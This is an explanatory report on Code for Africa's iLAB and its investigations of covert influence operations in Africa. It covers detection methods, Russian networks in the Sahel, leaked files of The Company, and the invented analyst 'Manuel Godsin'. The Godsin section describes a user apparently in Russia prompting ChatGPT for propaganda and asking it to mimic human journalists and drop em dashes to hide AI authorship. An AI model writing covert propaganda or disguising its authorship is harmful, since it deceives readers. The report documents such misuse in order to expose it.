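# Code for Africa's iLAB and its investigations of foreign influence operations in Africa

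## What is iLAB, and how does it investigate an influence operation?

iLAB is the technical investigations team of Code for Africa (CfA), a non-profit network of data journalists, programmers and analysts with staff across the continent. It investigates influence operations, meaning organised, deceptive efforts to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Most of the foreign campaigns in its published work have links to Russia, so a few Russian names recur. The Wagner Group is the mercenary company that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded, and Africa Corps is the defence ministry force that took over from it in Africa. African Initiative is a Moscow-based, state-funded news agency that launched in 2023 and addresses African audiences.

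Justin Arenstein founded CfA in 2012 and still leads it. According to a recruitment notice from Code for Africa (2025), CfA has over 120 staff in 26 countries, and iLAB is part of the African Network of Centres for Investigative Reporting (ANCIR), an association of newsrooms that CfA runs. The team does forensic work that member newsrooms cannot manage alone. Its starting date is somewhat unclear. DW Akademie's *Disinformation campaigns*, a 2021 interview by the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, dates the team's incubation phase to 2019. But an undated ANCIR page describes an "iLab" help desk that answered reporters' questions within 36 hours, on anything from document metadata to the hidden owners of companies. The name probably predates the focus on disinformation.

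Allan Cheboi, a former cybercrime investigator at the accounting firm KPMG, was one of the first recruits and led the team into 2023. The University of Pretoria's *Welcome Ms. Athandiwe Saba* describes Saba, a data journalist and former deputy editor of the *Mail & Guardian*, as the team's managing editor. Much of the work appears through the African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO), a research coalition, and the rest through partner newsrooms. CfA founded ADDO in 2020 with the DT Institute and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), according to *Transparency and trust* (Mwale et al, 2023).

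CfA also runs PesaCheck, a separate service that checks whether claims are true. iLAB investigates who is spreading a claim and whether they are pretending to be someone else. In *Battling Disinformation with Code for Africa*, Stempeck (2023) describes the team as using a growing stock of fact-checks like dots on a map. Fact-checking a post doesn't establish whether it belongs to a covert campaign, because a false post may be an honest mistake and a campaign can include accurate posts.

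*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* is Meta's category for groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them, regardless of what they post. *Foreign information manipulation and interference* (FIMI) is the European Union's term, also used by CfA, for deliberate and coordinated manipulation of information by foreign state or non-state actors and their proxies. Calling an operation FIMI is therefore a claim that foreign actors are involved, though not necessarily a government. *Information laundering* means passing a claim through several outlets until it looks like independent reporting.

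### Partners, money and independence

Meta works with CfA and funds it, including for research on influence operations. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), an August report on invented journalists in African news outlets, was a joint project of CfA and the network-analysis company Graphika "with support from Meta". Meta hosts many of the accounts that such reports expose, decides which of them to remove, and benefits from looking responsive. An investigator with ties to Meta might go easy on the company, or might look hardest at Facebook. There is some evidence against the first worry. TruthAfrica, a project that CfA joined as a partner, published a piece on how Meta's retreat from professional fact-checking could worsen misinformation in Nigeria. In its 2026 work on websites that recruit Africans for Russia's war, iLAB called on Meta, TikTok and Google to do more.

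TruthAfrica raises a different problem because a government wanted the work done. Holan (2025), who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, reports that Poland's foreign ministry noticed false claims about Africa circulating in Poland and sought to fund journalism that would debunk them. The Pravda Association, a Polish fact-checking group unrelated to the pro-Kremlin website network of the same name, took on the project and brought in CfA for its African expertise. Poland has strong interests regarding Russia, and these matter even if no official edits a draft, because the ministry paid for work on a particular subject. The project's senior editor, Eva Vajda, told Holan that her team picked topics European readers would recognise, such as Covid and the war in Ukraine. TruthAfrica's *Why Africa's Information Space Is Europe's Concern*, which launched the project's newsletter, justifies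 the work largely in terms of European security.

Other governments have supported CfA's work indirectly. Germany's development ministry supported the DW Akademie project that worked with iLAB. The Danish embassy in Washington supported *The Disinformation Landscape in West Africa and Beyond* (le Roux and Knight, 2023), an Atlantic Council report to which CfA contributed.

CfA's reply comes mostly from interviews that Stempeck conducted in mid-2022 for Code for All, a federation that CfA belongs to. CfA puts an independence clause in every funding contract and avoids funders with obvious agendas, "like certain governments". Stacy Ewah, then a programme manager, said that CfA could not have funders "suggesting they're the editor". A job description from Code for Africa (2023) also rules out any applicant who has served in a government intelligence agency. These safeguards help protect the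 content of finished reports, but they do much less to protect the choice of which investigations get a budget, and they don't specify which governments count as having an agenda.

### From a suspicious post to a finding

CfA's job descriptions, Cheboi's talks and the published cases show a fairly regular order of work.

An investigation begins with a lead, which may be a hashtag that trends unusually fast, several fact-checks of the same false claim, or a match with one of the watchword lists that local staff compile in their own languages. Sometimes a technology company supplies the lead. The analysts turn it into a testable hypothesis and then collect evidence. In 2022 the team's tools included CrowdTangle, Meta's search tool for public posts, and CivicSignal, CfA's own system for monitoring news media. Saving copies of posts is important because they tend to disappear once an operator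 notices attention. *Shadow Wars* (Cheboi, 2023), a slide presentation on influence operations, supports many of its examples with links to web archives.

The next step is to check identities and images. Investigators can run a reverse-image search to find earlier copies of a profile photograph, and write to a university to check a claimed degree. CfA did both in 2026 when it investigated Manuel Godsin, an invented analyst. Investigators check documents in similar ways. TruthAfrica's *Did Washington Post amplify Moroccan propaganda?* examined a Syrian intelligence memo that supposedly tied Iran to the Polisario Front, the movement fighting Morocco for the independence of Western Sahara. Moroccan media said the memo was discovered when the Assad government fell in December 2024, but TruthAfrica found a sharper copy posted in April 2023 on a Facebook page celebrating the Moroccan armed forces.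 The earlier post does not quite prove that the memo was forged, though the memo also lacks a date and uses a style of numerals that Syria does not.

Comparing texts and posting times shows how a claim spreads and changes. In the same case, Algeria's ambassador to Syria told a television channel on 1 December 2024 that about 500 Algerian citizens lived in Aleppo. CfA's analysis found that within hours an Algerian website had reported that 500 Algerians were "stranded" in a besieged city. TruthAfrica found that a Moroccan pundit called them soldiers the same day, and that by 3 December a Moroccan outlet had described most of them as Polisario fighters. Repeated wording can also reveal who is involved in an operation. Cheboi reports that China recruited 44 academics, activists and pundits to write favourable articles, many of which shared identical phrases across several countries.

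The analysts then check domain and hosting records, which show a website's registration date and the server that delivers it. These records can contradict a site's account of its history. Next, the analysts draw a network graph, in which each dot is an account, author or website and each line is a connection such as a republished article. The graph makes clusters easy to see. But the analyst decides which connections to include, and a graph based on shared articles will link people who sincerely shared an article as readily as those paid to share it.

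The analysis ends with a statement of confidence. Graphika and CfA rated the personas they identified as fake at either high or medium confidence, using medium when, for instance, a suspect byline matched the name of a real expert. Editors with a newsroom background then rewrite the analysis for different readers. Meta wants specific accounts it can act on, while a policymaker usually wants to know the narrative and who is behind it.

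### An invented example

Suppose three Facebook pages, presented as local news outlets in Bamako, Niamey and Abidjan, publish the same 90-word paragraph accusing a UN mission of arming jihadists, all at 09:00 on the same Tuesday. Each page links to its own website, and the three websites share a server. This invented example is meant to show how strong each clue is as evidence.

Nobody reproduces 90 words by accident, so the shared text rules out independent writing. All three could still have openly copied a common source, such as a press release or a popular Telegram post, so the analyst looks for the earliest version.

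The shared posting time is weak evidence of coordination, because people often schedule posts on the hour. If each page chose from twelve hourly slots at random, the chance that the second and third would both match the first is 1/12 × 1/12, or one in 144, and anyone who monitors thousands of pages will see that constantly. If each page instead chose a minute at random from a twelve-hour day, the chance would be 1/720 × 1/720, or about one in 518,000. A press release embargoed until nine o'clock would also produce the match every time. Repeated matches at unusual minutes, such as 9:17, over weeks and with different texts, would be far better evidence.

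The shared server links the three websites in a way that readers of the pages cannot see. If it also hosts 5,000 unrelated websites, as cheap shared hosting often does, the link is almost no evidence that the three are connected. If it hosts only these three, one person or firm probably set them up, though that could be a web designer with three customers.

This last possibility is realistic. For *Who funds Algeria’s independent media?*, TruthAfrica worked with CfA to identify 24 Algerian news sites that used the same web developer, Ultra Digital. Much of their content was duplicated, and 18 carried favourable material about Ooredoo, a telecom company majority-owned by the Qatari state. But TruthAfrica called the idea that Ooredoo was funding the outlets "plausible but not conclusive" and acknowledged that Ultra Digital might just be a successful business.

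In the invented case, the clues are stronger together than apart. A press release could explain the matching text and posting time, and a shared web designer could explain the common server, but neither explains all three. A small media group with three national editions would be an innocent explanation for all of them. If the pages name their common owner, they are coordinated but honest. If they claim to be rival local newsrooms, the analyst has a good case for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but no evidence yet of a link to Moscow.

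### Coordination, operator, state

Investigators need separate evidence to show that accounts are coordinated, that a particular firm runs them, and that a particular state directs that firm. Outsiders can often establish coordination from public posts, as in the example.

To name an operator, an investigator needs evidence that ties the accounts to a person or organisation, such as a phone number, a payment or a private message. AUBG's *Africa's Ghost Reporters* (2025) describes how the journalist Philip Obaji and Al Jazeera's investigative unit used document metadata, WhatsApp messages and financial transactions to pursue the people behind a set of fake bylines.

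Showing that a state directs an influence operation requires evidence of orders, budgets or reporting lines. Internal documents can provide this evidence, but the content of posts cannot, because many people admire Russia or resent France without being paid to. Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, worked from a leak of more than 1,400 pages that included 76 internal documents of "The Company", a network of former Prigozhin employees also known as Africa Politology. The consortium concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, leads the network.

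The distinction matters when contractors are involved. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes an Israeli company that trained government employees in Angola in a course that included a supervised influence operation. An investigator who identified only the company would have reported an Israeli campaign and missed the Angolan officials taking part.

Technology companies have a large advantage over outside investigators because their platforms process every login and advertising payment. A platform can check whether three supposedly rival pages are run from the same device or pay with the same card, while outsiders see only what it displays. Facebook shows the countries of a page's administrators, which is how TruthAfrica learned that people in France and Qatar, as well as Morocco, ran the page that first posted the Syrian memo. It does not show their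 names or bank details. allAfrica's *Russia's Military Recruitment Networks Exploit Western Tech Platforms* (2026) recounts that, in the case of the recruitment websites, iLAB's investigators urged platforms to examine billing records and account details because outsiders cannot see them.

AI companies hold another kind of record, their users' prompts. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), which carries CfA's Godsin investigation, notes that OpenAI could read Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its own model had been misused for propaganda campaigns in several African countries, according to RFI's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*. Such records are hard to get any other way, but each company sees only its own service, and outsiders mostly have to take its summary on trust.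 A prompt that mentions a manager also suggests that an organisation is involved, but doesn't show who pays it.

### The range of cases

Russia dominates the foreign cases. In 2022 CfA identified at least 175 Facebook pages behind a surge of pro-Russian content across 21 African countries, according to ISS Africa. Other cases include the Chinese pundits, the Moroccan claims about Polisario fighters and the Algerian sites promoting a Qatari-owned company. Many cases are domestic, including paid trolls on Kenyan Twitter, a 2020 campaign against Uganda's opposition under the hashtag #StopHooliganism, and sockpuppets (fake personas controlled by someone else) that praised Angola's ruling party. CfA was also the only African member of a Forbidden Stories investigation into companies that sell disinformation to private clients, according to Daily Maverick.

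Funding, data access and methods all shape this list, so it is not a ranking of states. Funding steers investigations towards Russia, at least in TruthAfrica's case. Data access steers them towards Facebook; Cheboi complained in 2022 that researchers had no view into TikTok, one of Kenya's main platforms. iLAB's methods work best on covert networks, while ISS Africa describes China as relying heavily on the open output of its state media, which gives an investigator no false identity to unmask. Researchers with a different focus produce different lists. In Sudan, the Thomson Foundation lists the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Russia and Israel among the outside powers supporting the warring sides' information campaigns.

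Outside counts also rank Russia high. YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) attributes 80 of 189 mapped campaigns, or about 42%, to Russian sponsors. This makes it unlikely that Russia's prominence is only a result of who funds CfA. But the map includes only campaigns that somebody looked for and found, so it may have the same gaps as CfA's investigations. To compare states fairly, investigators would have to start without a suspect. For example, they could run the same checks on every large political page in one country over one month.

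## What did the investigations find in the Sahel and Central Africa?

Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in July 2023. The new governments moved closer to Russia and turned against France, the former colonial power, whose troops had fought jihadist groups in the region since 2013. When the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to reverse Niger's coup by force, the three juntas formed the Alliance of Sahel States (AES). Further south, the Central African Republic had hosted Russian military instructors since 2018.

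CfA contributed to several studies of what people in these countries were seeing online. Its role ranged from writing whole chapters to advising on search terms.

### What people posted about Russia and ECOWAS

Bradshaw and Haque wrote *Strategic Authoritarian Narratives in the Sahel* for the National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that promotes democracy abroad. They used the monitoring tool NewsWhip to collect over 13,000 Facebook posts from June 2023 to March 2024 that matched a list of French and English keywords. They removed duplicates and drew a random sample of 1,700, which trained coders sorted by theme and attitude. CfA's investigators helped choose the keywords, and the study lists Arenstein, Cheboi and Saba as contributors.

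The coders found these numbers of posts for and against each subject:

| Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 146 | 7 |
| AES | 38 | 6 |
| ECOWAS | 36 | 101 |
| United States | 14 | 26 |
| France | 4 | 72 |

Of the 146 posts that favoured Russia, 135 were in French. They appeared fairly steadily, while attacks on France peaked after the coup and then declined.

The table is a poor guide to public opinion because the search terms included "Long live Russia" and "Down with France" but no slogans against Russia, so the search would miss many of Russia's critics. The study's percentages should also be read with care. Bradshaw and Haque put posts about current disputes, such as sanctions, at 31% of the total, but their categories add up to 2,269, so some posts must have received more than one label.

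The coders recorded what each post said, not who was behind it. Bradshaw and Haque define strategic authoritarian narratives as stories that authoritarian states use deliberately. But the pan-African posts in their sample, which resembled known Russian propaganda, came mainly from local news sources, some of them state-controlled.

### Networks before the Niger coup

The Atlantic Council's June 2023 report examined the accounts in more detail. Cheboi, Arenstein and Christian Ngnie of CfA wrote the sections on Côte d'Ivoire and Niger, and le Roux and Knight covered Mali, Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic.

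Between November 2021 and June 2022, CfA mapped about 225 Facebook accounts that pushed pro-Russian and anti-French messages across the Sahel, often with identical text. About 51% of the administrators were in Mali, 10% in France and just under 10% in Côte d'Ivoire. CfA thought the network looked like a franchise that local contractors ran on a Russian model. The identical text is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but not that anyone was paid to run them.

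One video popular within the network, from April 2022, supposedly showed a Wagner fighter escaping from jihadists in Mali, with French and US flags pinned behind his captors. Twenty-three pro-Russian accounts spread it, and it had 1.8 million views by mid-June. CfA traced the earliest post to Afrique Média, a pan-African television channel based in Cameroon.

CfA also tested a recording in which Côte d'Ivoire's president and a former Malian prime minister, Boubou Cissé, seemed to plot against Mali's junta. Software compared the voice presented as Cissé's with his real speeches and gave similarity scores of 78–82%, below the 85% that CfA required for a match. CfA concluded that a machine might have simulated the voice. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a human impersonator or a badly compressed WhatsApp file could also lower the scores.

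In Niger, CfA found only five Facebook pages and six Twitter accounts working together between March and June 2022. These pages and accounts called the government a French puppet. Almost all the pro-Russian material from inside Niger was about events elsewhere, especially in Mali.

Cheboi had also worked with Knight on a study of Burkina Faso before its January 2022 coup. Facebook pages run from the country mentioned Wagner 66 times in the two years to 12 September 2021. The next day Reuters reported that Mali was negotiating with the group, and mentions jumped. Over the four months before the coup, engagement with posts mentioning Wagner rose by 6,363%. That percentage exaggerates the change because engagement started so low, and major news from a neighbouring country would have prompted discussion even without a covert campaign.

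The evidence of Russian sponsorship was stronger in the Central African Republic, because le Roux and Knight could use company records. *Tourist*, a 2021 feature film about a heroic Russian instructor, premiered there, and Prigozhin held 49% of the company that owned the rights to it. The Atlantic Council's own researchers, not CfA, made that finding.

### Was anyone coordinating the response to Niger's coup?

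CfA was still tracking these networks when Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. In Inkstick's *Disinformation Around Niger’s Coup Falls in the Crosswinds of Geopolitics*, Eliud Akwei, a senior data analyst at CfA, said his team had found anti-French and anti-ECOWAS narratives, as well as coordinated amplification of certain pro-Russian ones. A transnational network of Facebook accounts spread much of this content. Most of its administrators were in countries such as Burkina Faso and Mali, a handful were in France and Belgium, and only a few were in Niger. Many of the accounts had also been active around Burkina Faso's coup the year before.

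Akwei counted at least two campaigns that announced the arrival of Wagner troops, one of which began with a Russian media outlet. But he gave these findings in an interview, without a sample size or a list of accounts, so they are harder to check than those in the Atlantic Council chapters.

Others saw less organisation. Ikemesit Effiong, an analyst at the Nigerian consultancy SBM Intelligence, told Agence France-Presse that the disinformation did not seem "particularly well coordinated or centrally managed" (Bakare and Rolandin, 2023, *Disinformation an 'easy sell' in post-coup Niger*). Insecurity Insight drew on about 1,500 Facebook comments for a briefing to aid agencies, *Pro-coup Opinions Dominate Debate on Social Media in Niger* (2023), and found no sign of a coordinated campaign for Russian interests. Its analysts thought the pro-Russian users looked isolated and their images homemade.

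These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Insecurity Insight stopped collecting data on 28 July, two days after the coup, while several of the pro-Russian campaigns that Inkstick describes date from August. Insecurity Insight also analysed the sentiment of comments, which is not a good way to find pages that share administrators. Like CfA, it noticed many coup supporters from Burkina Faso and Mali, and it could not rule out that some profiles were fake.

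Effiong was talking about central management, whereas Akwei was talking about coordinated amplification, which several groups can each carry out on their own pages without taking orders from one office. Bakare and Rolandin describe one such group, a media firm founded by the pro-Russian businessman Harouna Douamba, which ran its own network of websites and Facebook pages. Most likely, a few organised networks were active among a much larger number of people who were excited, angry or misinformed.

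### Cartoons and cultural centres

TruthAfrica's *The role of cartoons in spreading disinformation in Africa* examines three animated propaganda videos. In the first, from 2019, a Russian bear rescues Central African animals from hyenas. In the second, which a Burkinabe Facebook page posted in December 2022, a rat with a French flag takes over a man's house until a Wagner fighter kills it with a sledgehammer. The third, from January 2023, shows Wagner troops and African soldiers fighting French zombies, and one post of it on X drew over 644,000 views. Two journalists working with the Pravda Association wrote the article. CfA's role was editorial, and Janet Heard, credited as iLAB's managing editor, was one of the three editors.

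Nobody has shown that AI made these cartoons, and TruthAfrica doesn't suggest that it did. All three appeared before text-to-video tools were widely available, so they were much more likely made with ordinary animation.

The evidence for Russian authorship is also weak. It relies on interviews by Agence France-Presse in January 2023. Emmanuel Dupuy, who heads a French think tank, pointed to Wagner's recognisable symbols, and an unnamed French military source blamed Russian trolls. But a Wagner supporter could also have drawn the group's hammer, and the French army was not neutral. The evidence is stronger for the bear video, which came from a Russian YouTube channel.

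TruthAfrica's *Soft power plays out in 'Russian Houses'*, from October 2025, covers cultural centres that operate mostly in the open, teaching Russian and helping students find places at Russian universities. The state agency Rossotrudnichestvo runs many of them, but local partners run others, including one in Chad managed by graduates of Russian universities. The article's writer and editor both worked for the Pravda Association, and it has no CfA credit. According to the article, people who attend a Russian House don't necessarily support Russian policy.

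A cultural centre can be useful for covert work as well as for open activities such as language classes, which are not influence operations because everyone knows who is behind them. INPACT's *From Dostoevsky to drone strikes* (2025), a separate investigation, found that some Russian Houses relied on recruits from activist groups that Russia had manufactured and that were implicated in covert operations.

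### The Company's own files

Almost all the findings so far come from outsiders studying public material. In 2026 they were able to compare that material with the internal files of The Company, the Russian network introduced earlier. An anonymous source had sent the files to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper, which shared them with Forbidden Stories and other newsrooms. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) does not list CfA among the partners, so the files are independent of its work.

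The consortium authenticated the documents through open-source research, earlier investigations and European security sources. The documents include expense reports, staff biographies and work plans, mostly for 2023 and 2024. The Company had a budget of nearly $7.3 million for January to October 2024. In May 2024, it spent the most on the Central African Republic, followed by Mali. Part of a budget of nearly $100,000 went to Lengo Sengo, a Central African radio station.

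Peruchon and Layan (2026) report in *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* that the accounts also list over 700 articles that the network paid West African outlets to publish between June and October 2024. At $250 to $700 each, the articles would have cost about $175,000 to $490,000 in total. They promoted the AES, supported the juntas and criticised international sanctions and the Western military presence, themes similar to those CfA had tracked. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, had already described the method in Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. He earned more from three planted articles than from a normal month's work, and later fled the country after his Russian employers threatened his life.

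This is strong evidence that Russians organised and paid for covert propaganda in these countries. The evidence that the Russian state directed it is good but less complete. In a 2023 document, The Company asked Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for information on French and US military plans. The Company also asked the SVR to place an agent in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic. European security sources told the consortium that the SVR was supervising the network directly by the end of that year. The money is harder to trace, partly because the network used cash.

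The files don't settle who ran the 225 accounts that CfA mapped in 2021 and 2022, because nearly all the files are more recent. But they make CfA's suspicion of a Russian sponsor more plausible, because several of The Company's managers had worked for Prigozhin in those years.

The Company's claims of success deserve much less trust than its receipts. Its staff claimed a decisive role in creating the AES, and took credit for Mali's 2023 mining code and Niger's decision to cancel a uranium licence held by the French firm Orano. Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) checked these claims and judged them false or wildly exaggerated. A Malian mining expert, Mamou Touré, wrote the main changes to the code. Bazoum had been considering cancelling Orano's licence before the coup. The juntas had their own obvious reason to band together, because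 ECOWAS was threatening to invade one of them. Africa Confidential relies heavily on unnamed analysts, but it offers a specific alternative explanation in each case.

The staff had good reason to exaggerate even in secret documents, because the readers of these reports controlled the budget and couldn't easily find out from St Petersburg why a minister in Niamey had signed something. If a campaign demanded a policy and the policy later happened, the staff could claim to have caused it with little chance of being caught. Peruchon and Layan noticed the same bias, including a habit of taking credit for other organisations' work.

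### Genuine support and hidden help

A youth conference in Bamako in September 2024 mixed sincere politics with covert sponsorship. The Company's plans describe negotiations with Mali's youth ministry to hold it, and Peruchon and Layan identified one of the network's media specialists filming there. Delegates recalled that the Russian House in Mali had paid their airfares. About 50 young people attended, and one Togolese delegate described the discussions as rich. At the end, the organisers asked guests to sign statements supporting their countries' entry into the AES, and a Senegalese delegate, Ousmane Sonko, refused. Niger's state newspaper still presented the event as a prelude to the alliance's first-year activities. Senegal, Guinea and Chad had not joined the alliance by March 2026.

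Russia played a role that was largely hidden from the delegates, though it didn't control them. It also exploited grievances online that it hadn't created. After Niger's coup, a rumour spread that France paid €0.80 a kilogram for the country's uranium and €200 elsewhere. The figures were false, but the resentment of France's role in Nigerien mining was real. Maixent Some, a Burkinabe analyst, told Bakare and Rolandin that anti-French feeling existed long before Russia arrived and that Moscow capitalised on it. He added that pan-African activists were using Russia for their own ambitions.

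Critics argue more broadly that talk of Russian manipulation treats Africans as passive and lets Western governments avoid discussing their own failures. Mark Duerksen and Jason Warner, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, reply that this scepticism helps Moscow deny what it is doing. They argue that modern campaigns work less by convincing people of falsehoods than by shifting what they talk about, often through local influencers. That is plausible, and the leaked payments support the last point. Using local influencers also makes influence very hard to measure, because paid and sincere influencers can say exactly the same things.

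The critics are most convincing about the effects of these operations. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security think tank, states that Russian foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) contributed to a significant rise in public support for Russia's leadership in Mali and Burkina Faso. It may have, but people had also watched French troops fail to stop the jihadists, and protesters in Burkina Faso cited Russia's apparent military success in Mali and the Central African Republic. Propaganda helped advertise that success, so the effects of propaganda and events are hard to separate.

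View counts are weak evidence of persuasion, since a view may come from another country, a critic or a fake account. Insecurity Insight put Facebook users at about 1.9% of Niger's population in early 2023, so few people there could have seen a Facebook post directly, though activists and radio stations can spread a claim further. At least one person does report being persuaded: Taiwo Abdulfatai, a 25-year-old Nigerian, told Inkstick that he supported the coup for a while because of claims he later learned were false. To know how common that is, researchers would need to survey similar people who had and hadn't seen the material, ideally before and after it circulated, and none of the studies here did.

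### An Israeli company with pro-Russian helpers

In February 2023 CfA published an investigation with Forbidden Stories that involved an Israeli company, Percepto International, and no Russian operator. CfA's account in Daily Maverick's *Age of Disinformation* describes Percepto's sockpuppet Anita Pettit, supposedly a French-Ghanaian investigative reporter in Paris. Percepto's chief executive, Royi Burstien, boasted about a fake French journalist to undercover reporters posing as clients.

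Five iLAB researchers contributed to the analysis. One of Pettit's profile photographs combined the pose, clothes and background of a Los Angeles model's picture with a different face. Most of the faces were those of a Jamaican-born engineer working in Russia. Percepto also cropped and mirrored stock photographs for Pettit's travel blog to defeat reverse-image searches. When the consortium asked whether it had created Pettit, Percepto answered "No", which is difficult to reconcile with the recordings.

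Burstien also described a campaign against the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Burkina Faso. In August 2020 the French magazine *Valeurs Actuelles* published an article linking the organisation to terrorists, an accusation the ICRC (2023) calls false. Burstien said Percepto had planted the story for a government client. Andrzejewski (2023) concludes in *The “masters of perception”* that the client was presumably the Burkinabe government, which would mean that a foreign operator ran the campaign for a domestic sponsor.

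Burstien was trying to make a sale, and his account of the results sounds similar to The Company's. He claimed that the charity's leader had flown in and more or less apologised to the client. The ICRC's president did meet Burkina Faso's president a month after the article was published, but at a press conference in Ouagadougou he defended talking to armed groups as a humanitarian necessity.

Two of the main accounts spreading the accusation, Les Analystes Du Faso and Burkina On Line, regularly promoted Wagner. An investigator who started with those accounts would have found pro-Russian activists attacking a Western charity and could easily have blamed Moscow.

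## How were invented African journalists and experts traced to Russia, and what did AI add?

From at least September 2024, African news sites ran articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political analyst with a Norwegian doctorate. Nobody has found credible evidence that he exists. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, a report on the abuse of ChatGPT, linked the name to a user who was probably in Russia. CfA's analysts then checked Godsin's background and traced where the articles had appeared.

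### The account behind the articles

Acting on a lead from Meta, OpenAI investigated an account whose user generated social media posts and long commentary articles about sub-Saharan Africa, mostly by prompting in English. The user sometimes entered instructions in Russian, including edits and detailed feedback on particular articles, and attributed them to a manager. OpenAI named the operation No Bell after an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonise Donald Trump's team.

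Most of the content praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some covered more local matters, such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya, or a claim that the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall was using a South African subsidiary to get round export controls.

The user tried to hide ChatGPT's role by asking it to write like a human journalist and avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Someone removed the dashes from one article before it appeared on a Ghanaian website, leaving the text garbled.

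Some of the content went to Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. One of them, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from an unrelated supplier. The long articles, many under Godsin's name, went to news websites. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but did not say how many ChatGPT had drafted.

### Checking Godsin

Godsin's author biographies listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen and an Oslo master's degree in crisis management. The University of Oslo told CfA that it offers no such programme and has no record of a student with that name, according to the investigation in Vanguard. OpenAI and CfA also found no trace of him in Bergen's library or Norway's national research database, where a doctoral thesis would normally appear. CfA couldn't find his books in any catalogue.

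A Sudanese organisation with the same name as Godsin's supposed employer, the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies, has a website and a small Facebook page. But CfA's email bounced, the contact form didn't work and nobody answered CfA's Facebook messages. The website gives 2022 as the founding year, but its domain dates from 2025. The operators may have created the institute to support Godsin, or they may have borrowed the name of a real one. Sudan has been at war since 2023, which could also explain why nobody replied.

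The photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile, apparently from the 2010s, on a Russian networking site for lawyers. This is good evidence that the biography is false, but very weak evidence about who wrote the articles, because operators often steal photographs and the student may have had nothing to do with the articles.

CfA confirmed 42 of OpenAI's 53 articles. At least 27 websites in eight African countries had published them 77 times. Platforms belonging to Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group, which runs the news site IOL, carried 45 of the 77 publications. ADF Magazine, a US Africa Command publication, gives lower CfA figures of 38 articles and 73 publications, probably from an earlier count.

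Earlier investigations had flagged 13 of the 27 sites for carrying state-sponsored narratives, but others looked neutral. The South African, a news site, ran a Godsin article as partner content under the name of its own campaign manager, and later promised tighter control over "paid content". If someone paid for the article, the payment would be a useful lead.

Several of these outlets had published invented authors before. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard and the Angolan crime-news site Na Mira do Crime had each run articles by both Godsin and João Fabunmi, a fictitious author from an earlier CfA investigation. Kenya's Capital FM, which ran one Godsin article, had previously published Yi Fan, a pro-China persona that investigators unmasked in September 2023.

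### The Orania story

One Godsin article spread far beyond the newspapers that first printed it. Independent Media published it on 25 September 2025 in the *Sunday Independent* and the *Sunday Tribune*, and on IOL. Godsin claimed that the United States, having cut aid to South Africa, was secretly helping Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in the Northern Cape. Godsin's evidence was social media posts that supposedly showed Starlink satellite kits in boxes with the seal of the Office of the First Lady.

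MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried the story through its partner programme. It was one of at least nine Godsin articles that MSN took from Independent Media. On 3 October the publisher retracted the story in full, though the notice named only the *Sunday Independent*. But the story was already circulating elsewhere. The African Diaspora News Channel, which has nearly two million subscribers on YouTube, made a video about it that spread on Nairaland, a Nigerian forum with 3.3 million members.

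Most of those subscribers and members probably never saw the claim. For those who did, each step made Godsin harder to notice. A Nairaland user would have seen a popular channel's video about a newspaper report, and would have had little reason to look up the reporter and no reason to check for a retraction in South Africa.

### How strong is the evidence of Russian control?

The two technology companies supply the best evidence. A manager corrected drafts in Russian, which suggests an organised operation with Russian-speaking staff. The language alone doesn't show that the staff were in Russia, since people in many countries work in Russian. OpenAI concluded only that the account "likely originated in Russia", and it did not publish the account data behind that judgement.

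Meta reached a similar conclusion from the Facebook pages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Russian network that aimed AI-generated content at sub-Saharan Africa while posing as grassroots news. ADF Magazine quotes Meta as saying that OpenAI's investigation was independent. The companies examined different records, but OpenAI started from Meta's lead, so its agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if each company had found the network alone. Outsiders could see for themselves that a few of the pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

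CfA's own evidence of a Russian connection is weaker. Its analysts compared Godsin's articles with those of African Initiative, the Russian state-funded agency. On 16 March 2025, African Initiative reported that South Africa's ambassador had 72 hours to leave the United States, and two days later African Times published an article by Godsin about it. This overlap is very weak evidence of a connection, because the United States did expel the ambassador that month and newspapers covered it widely.

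In September 2024 African Initiative blamed instability in the Central African Republic on Bancroft, an American security company. A few days later, a Godsin article making similar claims appeared on IOL and in the *Sunday Independent*. This match is stronger evidence than the previous one because far fewer commentators would choose that subject independently. CfA found similar sequences for other stories, and the African outlets often used pictures from Russian-linked Telegram channels. Even so, African Initiative publishes constantly on African politics, so some matches would occur by chance. Estimating how many would require knowing how often Godsin wrote about subjects that African Initiative hadn't recently covered.

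CfA puts the most emphasis on the Strategic Culture Foundation, a website that the US government has sanctioned and links to the Russian state. On 18 September 2025, IOL published a Godsin article that accused Crisis Action, a British NGO, of shaping protests in South Africa. Strategic Culture republished it word for word on 2 October. CfA calls this "the smoking gun for external IO [influence operation] amplification".

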